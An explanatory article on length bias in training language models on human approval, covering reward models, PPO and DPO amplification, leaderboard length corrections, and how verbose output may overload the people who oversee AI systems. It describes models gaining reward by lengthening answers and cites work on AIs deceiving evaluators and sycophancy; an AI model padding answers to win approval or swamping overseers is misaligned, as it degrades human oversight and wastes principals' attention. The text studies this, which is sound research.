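# Length bias in language models trained on human approval, and unintended information overload

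## Training on approval and the limits of a reader's attention

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn much of their style from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a program learns to predict which answer people will pick, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. One known fault of this method is length bias. Judges, whether human or machine, tend to prefer the longer of two answers by more than its extra content justifies, so a model that learns from them learns to write more. Readers then spend more time on its answers and may reach information overload, where more material makes their decisions worse because their attention is limited.

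Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant whether the company can still leave a hosting contract that renews on 1 March. The assistant could answer in 40 words: "Yes. Clause 14 allows cancellation if written notice reaches the supplier at least sixty days before renewal, so the letter must arrive by 31 December. There is no exit fee, but the company loses its prepaid support credit of £2,000." A 400-word answer could give the same date and the same £2,000 loss, but add a paragraph on how renewal clauses usually work, a list of points to weigh, a comparison of staying and leaving, advice to consult a lawyer and an offer to draft the letter. A hurried rater who is paid to compare pairs of answers all day may choose the longer one, but a manager with eleven other decisions waiting probably needs the shorter one.

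The rater quite possibly chooses the 400-word answer. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; web version still under revision in September 2026) that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, though not every user likes them. The manager needs only the 40-word answer, unless the other 360 words contain something important, such as a side agreement that changes the notice period. In that case the short answer is a bad one. A bias towards length is hard to spot because length is not a fault in itself.

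### How approval becomes training

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. It can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large Llama base model, which names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, gives two sentences and stops. So training on answers can at first make a model's output shorter, because the model learns not to ramble.

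In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became the standard, used roughly 10,000 examples. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models. This stage teaches the model to answer questions, but not which of two acceptable answers is better.

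Pairwise comparisons supply that signal. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the preferred one. To turn the marks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired contests. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

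Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%.

The reward model is a language model with a small added layer that outputs one such score for any prompt and answer. Training adjusts these scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below.

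This formula uses only the rater's choice, not the reason for it. Suppose raters pick the longer answer in 60 of every 100 pairs of otherwise equally good answers. The best-fitting scores then put the longer answers ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. Answers that won 60 of every 100 comparisons because they were slightly better would get the same 0.41-point lead.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the human. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

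objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For each answer the policy writes, we divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the starting model gave it, and take the logarithm; the divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small β lets it move further to increase reward. The problem has an exact solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward / β).

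*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study that found reward scores rising with length, names two conditions for the procedure to work. The reward model has to match what people want, and the optimisation has to raise the reward without straying too far from a sensible starting point. The KL penalty serves the second condition. It cannot repair a failure of the first, because it restrains the pursuit of a 0.41-point gain in reward equally whether or not the gain is deserved.

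Most experiments on length use one of a few algorithms for this step:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second learned model to estimate how much reward to expect at each token, then makes tokens that led to more than expected likelier and the others less likely. It limits how much any one update can gain from changing those probabilities, so a single lucky batch of answers cannot pull the policy far.
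- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the group. This removes the need for PPO's second model and saves memory.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the raters' pairs themselves, with no separate reward model, by widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers relative to the starting model. It pursues the same penalised objective, so a taste for length in the pairs can still reach the policy.

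Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the result, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against tests. Developers can then replace the reward model with that check, which typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Models tend to write more under this training too, but Lambert distinguishes it from early RLHF, which made answers longer for only marginal gains in preference. With automatic checks, the extra tokens accompany better results, and many of them are reasoning that comes before the answer.

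Much of what an organisation asks of an assistant can't be checked automatically. No test suite can determine whether a summary of a contract dispute is good, or whether it is twice as long as it should be. Human approval is still the measure of quality for such tasks. Lambert notes that reasoning models, which depend heavily on automatic checks for mathematics and code, still go through large amounts of RLHF.

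Lambert illustrates the effect with two answers to the question of what RLHF is, both from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model writes four paragraphs of prose. After preference training, its answer contains similar information, by Lambert's account, but has numbered points and bold headings, followed by a list of applications and a list of challenges. The second answer is also clearly longer, although the developers used a version of DPO that controls for length. One pair of answers is weak evidence about models in general.

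### Length, verbosity, density and overload

Complaints about long-winded AI systems tend to conflate several things. Length is only a count of words or tokens. The second answer about the hosting contract is ten times as long as the first, but we can't infer anything about its quality from that.

Verbosity is text that a writer could cut without hindering the reader's purpose. "It is worth noting that the deadline for giving notice does in fact fall on 31 December" gives the manager no more information than "Notice is due by 31 December". Because verbosity depends on the reader's purpose, a paragraph on how renewal clauses usually work is padding for the manager but useful to a trainee in the legal department.

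Density is how much a reader must work out per word. "Cl. 14(b): 60d written notice pre-renewal, subj. cl. 9" is shorter than either answer, but the manager must count back from 1 March and look up clause 9. Dense material takes longer per word even when someone reads it aloud. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, a review of research on reading speed, cites a finding that the ideal pace for radio news is 170 words a minute for dense messages and 190 for less dense ones. A developer who rewards answers just for being short may therefore save the reader less time than the word count suggests.

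A reader can be overloaded even when every answer is as short as it can be. A manager who receives forty such answers in an hour, each requiring a decision, may approve the last dozen without much thought.

Evidence that judges favour length does not by itself show that readers are overloaded. The usual worry assumes that training on biased judgements makes answers longer, that the longer answers are verbose, and that the verbosity overloads readers. Any of these assumptions can be false. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, since longer answers can be more informative. Even when an answer is padded, a reader with enough time can get through it without being overloaded.

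### What a reader can take in

The person who rates an AI system's answers is usually not its principal, the person, company or team of reviewers that the system acts for and that must check its work. The rater briefly compares two answers and never has to act on either, while the principal has to act on the system's work and is responsible for the outcome. The principal's task is also growing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that as assistants take on more complex work, people need more and more time to evaluate all of it, and that users already don't see some of it.

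Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the principal's difficulty in a 1971 essay on how to design organisations. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces the main passages. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The line is still a starting point for research on organisations. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, use it to introduce a discussion of how control systems, communication, governance and incentives steer attention inside a firm.

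Simon also argued in the essay that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and suggested that friends work out what their newspaper cost them, counting the time they spent reading it. Simon held that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information that others used to receive than it produces. By that standard, an assistant that reads a fifty-page contract for a manager and returns 400 words is a clear gain, but one that returns 400 words on each of thirty matters nobody would otherwise have looked into adds to the load, however good the summaries are.

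Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. At roughly 240 words a minute, a reader can get through 2,400 words in ten minutes. In that time, they could finish ten 150-word reports with almost four minutes to spare, but would get through only 40% of ten 600-word reports.

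| Reading speed (words a minute) | Words in ten minutes | Share read of ten 150-word reports | Share read of ten 600-word reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 1,750 | 100% | 29% |
| 240 | 2,400 | 100% | 40% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 100% | 50% |

The reader could not finish the long reports in time just by reading faster. That would require 600 words a minute, and Brysbaert quotes the psychologist Tinker's judgement that 500 is very fast even with easy material.

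Which 40% of the text gets read depends on the reader's habits. A reader who takes the reports in order finishes four and never opens the other six, while one who gives each report a minute reads the first 240 words of all ten and misses the rest. If one of the ten contains a serious mistake, and it is equally likely to be in any of them, the reader who goes in order has a 40% chance of opening the right report. With the short reports that chance is 100%, although this helps only if the short version still contains the detail that reveals the mistake. All these figures overstate how much a reader can cover, because they leave no time for checking a source or redoing a calculation.

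A rater who compared the two versions of a single report would notice none of this. A 600-word report takes two and a half minutes to read, and on its own it may well be the better version. The loss appears only when ten reports arrive together, and the rater sees just one of them. This can happen even if every report is accurate and nobody planned it, under any definition of intent. Can training that rewards approval overload the people who oversee AI systems, and so let mistakes get past them, even though no system intends to conceal anything?

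## Why longer answers score higher with people, reward models and AI judges

The worry about overload depends first on the claim that judges give answers too much credit for length. People, reward models trained on people's choices, and general-purpose language models told to pick the better of two answers all tend to favor longer answers. Some of this preference is justified, because longer answers are often more complete. Only the rest is bias, and it is hard to measure.

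### Holding the content fixed

Length bias, defined exactly, is a preference for the longer of two answers with the same content. If a judge compares many such pairs and may also declare a tie, we can write its bias as

b = P(picks the longer answer) − P(picks the shorter answer)

A score of 0 means no bias, +1 means the judge always picks the longer answer, and −1 means it always picks the shorter one. Raters who choose the longer of two equally good answers in 60 of every 100 pairs have a bias of +0.2. Whether two answers have "the same content" depends on the reader, as verbosity does.

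We can't measure a rater's length bias just by counting how often longer answers win. Suppose an unbiased rater compares 100 pairs of answers. In 40 pairs, the longer answer is better because it contains a fact that the shorter one needed but left out. In 10, the longer answer is worse because it rambles or adds a mistake. The other 50 pairs are equally good, so the rater tosses a coin. The longer answer wins 40 + 25 = 65 times on average, even though the rater is unbiased. Counting wins can also miss a real bias. If the longer answer is better in 10 pairs, worse in 50 and equal in 40, a rater who breaks every tie in favour of length picks the longer answer exactly half the time.

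A correlation between length and score doesn't show that length itself raises the score, because length and content vary together in ordinary judgements. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content, though such pairs are few and somewhat artificial. They can also take ordinary judgements, which are plentiful, and estimate how each would have gone if the answers had been equally long, but no statistical method completely separates the effects of length and content.

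### People who rate answers

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it listed excessive verbosity among the model's limitations. OpenAI (2022) blamed biases in the training data ("trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive") and over-optimisation, which means pushing a model too far towards an imperfect reward. The trainers had ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI gave no figure for the effect, but it had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. The word "look" suggests that OpenAI didn't think the longer answers were always more comprehensive.

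Psychologists who study persuasion describe a similar shortcut called "length implies strength". People who aren't thinking hard about a message tend to take the amount of argument in it as a sign that the case is good. This shortcut would fit the hurried rater better than the manager.

Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had measured how much length affected people's preferences in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose human summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, but the models still learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers adjusted for length, people's preference for the models' summaries over the human ones fell by about five percentage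 points, with the largest model's summaries still preferred about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a version of the same size without feedback training.

The raters in this experiment agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). When raters scored the summaries on separate qualities, the feedback-trained models did better on all of them, especially coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary contains. A 45-token summary has room for more of the post than a 30-token one. Adjusting for length therefore removes credit the summaries earned for coverage as well as credit for padding, so the "third" is probably closer to an upper limit on the bias than to a measurement of it.

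Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. An answer that is too short has presumably left something out, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length. The result may have more to do with how easily judges notice each flaw, since anyone can see that an answer is short, but finding a false statement takes knowledge or a search. Wu and Aji also found that rating several dimensions separately, instead of giving one overall score, made language models better evaluators, particularly of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

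### Reward models trained on their choices

A reward model is trained on which answers raters chose, not why, so it may learn to use length even where the raters had other reasons. Singhal and colleagues tested this on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. RLCD has no human judges. A language model wrote both answers to each prompt, with instructions that made one of them worse.

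For each dataset, the table shows how often the preferred answer was the longer one and how strongly the reward model's scores rose with length across eight answers to the same prompt. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation with length | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
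|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

The preference for longer answers looks stronger in the reward models than in the data. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This gives 76% for WebGPT, 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD, compared with 56%, 60% and 63% in the data. The comparison is rough because the correlations come from freshly generated answers, not the original pairs.

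"Balancing" in the table means removing the advantage of length from the training data. For each difference in length, such as 20 tokens, Singhal and colleagues discarded surplus pairs so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, the reward model then did barely better than chance. Reliance on length may not fully explain this result, because balancing also shrinks the dataset and removes pairs in which the longer answer won because it was more complete. And if the preferred answers in the test pairs also tend to be longer, even a reward model that rightly ignores length will lose accuracy on them.

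Singhal and colleagues also added pairs to the data in which an answer to the question is preferred to an answer to an unrelated question. Accuracy held up, at 62.5%, 72.6% and 80%, while the correlations with length fell to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43. Much of the reliance on length had therefore not helped predict which answers people would prefer or upvote.

The reward models' mistakes also suggest that they favor length itself. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, which means that the model had learned little from them. When the model correctly gave the preferred answer a much higher score, that answer was usually the longer one. Its large errors nearly always favored a rejected answer that was longer than the preferred one. If length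 were only a proxy for completeness, we would not expect so many confident errors of this kind.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and found that scores rose strongly with length across 4,000 outputs. They treat length as a confounder because it influences raters and also correlates with the qualities raters are supposed to judge. Their analysis helps explain why routine testing can miss a reward model's reliance on length. Such a model can score almost perfectly on held-out comparisons if the same preference for longer answers shaped those comparisons too. Problems appear when the policy writes answers unlike any in the data.

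### Padded and truncated answers for AI judges

Developers who can't afford human raters often ask a language model to compare two answers to a question. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five such judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, adding detail and elaboration but no new facts, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178.

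This test alone can't distinguish a judge that penalizes padding from one that penalizes length. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a copy of the longer one with roughly the last 60% removed. The full answers averaged 485 words. The longer answer is better in these pairs, so a fair judge should choose it. A judge biased towards length would choose it too, so only the padded pairs can reveal that bias.

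The table gives the bias b on the padded pairs under three prompts, and the share of truncated pairs in which the judge chose the full answer under the plain prompt.

| Judge | Plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders | Chose the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
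| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise answer. Claude also chose the full answer every time the alternative was truncated, so it was apparently penalising filler rather than length.

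I'd expect these scores to move in a larger test, however.

Claude's score of −0.12 means it picked the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. With 50 pairs, chance alone can shift a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so the results for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no bias, and Gemini Flash's +0.24 is borderline. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length.

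The prompt also matters. The most elaborate one asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and Soumik ran it twice, once with the answers in each order. On a separate benchmark, it raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%. But under this prompt, all five judges favoured the longer answer in the padded pairs. Two of the five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to reward elaboration.

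Formatting had a larger effect than padding on most of the judges. When the same content was shown in plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold type, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version by between +0.40 and +0.76, while GPT-4o preferred it by +0.10. Two human annotators comparing 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Long answers often have more formatting, so an apparent preference for length in everyday use may partly be a preference for formatting.

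Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, and developers have since released newer models. The scores are good evidence that AI judges differ in how they treat length, but developers can't use them to determine whether a current judge favors longer or shorter answers.

### Correcting a leaderboard by regression

Public rankings of language models depend on thousands of ordinary judgements, too many for anyone to rewrite the answers to equal length, so two of the best-known rankings correct for length statistically.

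AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and has a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily inflate the win rate by prompting the model for more detail. GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers have a win rate of 50% by definition, because they are the baseline. The rate fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

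Their correction fits a formula to the judge's recorded preferences:

P(model's answer preferred) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term is the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight the judge gives to length. The tanh function makes the effect level off, so a gap of two standard deviations counts for only about a quarter more than a gap of one. The third term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other, with γ as the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the probabilities over all 805 instructions.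 The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The corrected rate need not be 50% for every prompt, because a very concise answer may really lack something. Rankings changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and climbed 20 places, while Guanaco 13B, a small open model with longer answers, fell 12 places. Proprietary models generally rose and open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which fits the suspicion that some developers had gained places through longer answers.

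The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that the AI judge had given length more weight than the voters did. The corrected ranking may still have some length bias, since the voters may also prefer longer answers.

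*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) applied a similar correction to the votes in LMSYS's Chatbot Arena. Arena already ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula, so LMSYS added terms for the difference in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It measured each difference as a share of the total, (A − B)/(A + B), so 20 extra tokens count for more between short answers (0.33 for 40 against 20) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 against 500). LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the three kinds of formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of extra length on this scale turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning, and one unit of extra lists into a 51% chance.

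When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Most of the voters' apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

With controls for all the style terms, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. With a control for length alone, Grok-2-mini dropped to 15th and Claude 3 Opus rose only two places.

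Both corrections control for a model's average strength, but not for the content of each answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which a model writes out its explanation, which makes the answer both longer and better. The formula then attributes part of the improvement to length. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula at first attributed the resulting losses to the short answers' length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the length weight lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. The coefficients are therefore evidence that length matters to voters and AI judges, but they combine bias toward length with a justified preference for more complete answers.

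### Newer reward models can err in the other direction

Organisations that rank models by human votes still correct for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for response length, formatting and loading time. Reward models have changed more, because their developers have tried to train the bias out.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four newer reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They used grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171) and a padded version of the correct one (477). An unbiased reward model should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one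 is padded. The last column shows the raw correlation between score and length on a separate, general benchmark.

| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | Padded correct solution beats wrong one | Raw correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
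| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa showed classic length bias. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was padded. Padding a correct solution made the four newer models 7.5 to 25 percentage points less likely to pick it. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers.

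Penalizing padding is reasonable when both answers are correct, but here it made the reward models score wrong answers above right ones. Part of the drop may instead come from mistakes or muddled wording that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, introduced when it wrote the padded versions.

The raw correlations would have led a developer to the opposite conclusion, because all five are positive, including the 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model that penalised padding most. Part of the reason is that these correlations pool answers to different prompts, and answers to prompts that call for length may also score higher. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation was only 0.10 on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with eight answers to each prompt, but they used different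 prompts and different models to write the answers.

Length is harder to separate from correctness in open-ended writing than in mathematics. On the AlpacaEval instructions, three of the four newer reward models still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13, while the fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, gave them slightly lower scores. Without pairs of answers that have the same content but different lengths, we can't tell whether the positive correlations reflect a remaining bias or fair credit for fuller answers.

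## How training turns a small preference for length into much longer answers

Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 53% of the time. We would need more than a thousand comparisons to be fairly sure that a bias this small exists, but training a model to maximize that judge's scores can still double the length of its answers.

### Why a small preference grows

Under the KL penalty, the best possible policy reweights the starting model's answers by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reward rises by a for every extra token and nothing else in the reward varies with length. Suppose also that the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The new distribution of lengths L is then

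p(L) ∝ exp(−(L − m)² / 2s²) × exp(aL/β) ∝ exp(−(L − m − as²/β)² / 2s²)

The second step completes the square and drops factors that don't contain L. The result is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is higher by as²/β.

With a = 0.002, s = 60 and β = 0.04 (the KL weight that Singhal and colleagues used in their experiments), the shift is 0.002 × 3,600 / 0.04 = 180 tokens, so a model that used to average 200 tokens now averages 380. Yet an answer that is 60 tokens longer scores only 0.12 points higher and wins 53% of comparisons.

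The gap between the two figures comes from dividing by β. For the judge, a 0.12-point difference means odds of exp(0.12), or 1.13 to 1, in favour of the longer answer. Training divides 0.12 by a β of 0.04, which gives 3, so the model's odds of producing the longer answer rather than the shorter one are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20. With β = 1, they would be multiplied by only 1.13, and the average answer would grow by seven tokens. Developers choose a much smaller β so that a modest preference for good answers produces good answers reliably, but this amplifies a preference for length just as much.

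The KL penalty eventually stops the growth because it rises with the square of the shift in average length. Raising the average by 60 tokens adds 0.12 points of reward and 0.02 of penalty. Raising it by 180 adds 0.36 of reward and 0.18 of penalty, and beyond that point each further token adds more penalty than reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied models that agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any measurable feature of an answer. To a first approximation, training shifts the feature's average by 1/β times its covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers. In the example above, the covariance between length and reward is as², so the shift is again 180 tokens.

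Training can therefore make answers longer even if the reward model doesn't reward length itself. For example, this will happen if a model's longer answers contain more facts and the reward model gives higher scores to answers with more facts. The size of the effect also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary in length. With a standard deviation of 30 tokens instead of 60, the shift would be 45 tokens, because there would be fewer long answers for training to reinforce.

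The 180-token increase illustrates the scale of the effect but doesn't predict the result of a real training run. Developers usually stop before the policy reaches the optimum, and a judge's preference for length may level off. The starting model would write an answer at least 180 tokens above its average only about once in 740 attempts, so the reward model would have been trained on few answers that long.

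### Three training runs and a reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 using reward models trained on three datasets: WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. For each reward model, they used PPO to train a supervised fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and compared its answers to 500 new prompts before and after PPO.

Average scores rose in all three settings. To see how much of the rise came from something other than length, the researchers sorted the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured the improvement within each band.

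| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Rise in reward | Share of rise not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement came from writing longer answers, which already scored higher before training. The 2% figure is imprecise because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. In a second run with three times the KL weight, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Stack's higher share may partly reflect a limit of about 256 tokens on each answer, which left the Stack model little room to gain reward by writing more.

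Two of the WebGPT examples show that the part of the reward that depends on length doesn't come only from padding. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO it gave seven sentences, including a claim that muscle control helps people "remain upright while sleeping", a remark about medication and a conclusion that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the original model chose paper and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then spent most of a long paragraph on the other options.

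The run with the higher KL weight also provides a rough test of the formula, which implies that tripling β should cut the added length to a third. On WebGPT the increase fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than predicted, but on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model to recognise harmless answers, and its scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO against that reward model did not make answers longer.

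Their most striking experiment dropped the learned reward altogether. The new reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length T:

reward = 1 − |length/T − 1|

The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a comparison, they had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's ordinary answers, with average lengths in brackets.

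| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that ignored the content of the answer did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. Differences of one or two points mean little with 500 prompts.

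The win rates came from simulated judges, a panel of 12 annotators built on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may be biased towards length. If so, both kinds of training could have won some comparisons just by producing longer answers. But the judges must have considered more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while training on length produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. The RLCD results fit this explanation, because without the penalty answers grew to 163 tokens and the advantage almost disappeared.

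Much of the extra length in the WebGPT column also seems to have been wasted. The learned reward produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, a difference of about 110 tokens per answer, but its win rate was only two points higher. Even if the judges were right about every pair, that is a very small improvement for so much extra text.

### Training on the pairs directly

DPO can also make answers much longer than those in its data, even though it has no separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier work. The preferred answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9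 against 35.2 for the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

In the run that Park and colleagues followed most closely, which used the conversation data, most of the lengthening happened early. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, answers grew to almost twice the starting model's length. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked in that period, and further training only made answers longer and moved the model further from its starting point.

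Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward. A policy trained this way behaves as if it were maximising

implicit reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability)

This quantity had little or no relation to length for the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation for answers the trained policy wrote. A developer who checked only the original pairs would have found nothing wrong. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so if the policy starts writing answers far longer than any in the set, the set has no comparisons that would correct this.

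Part of that 30% to 46% may be an effect of arithmetic, however, so the doubling in length is stronger evidence. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The tokens the policy writes are, on average, ones that training made more likely, so a longer answer tends to have a larger sum even if training never favoured length.

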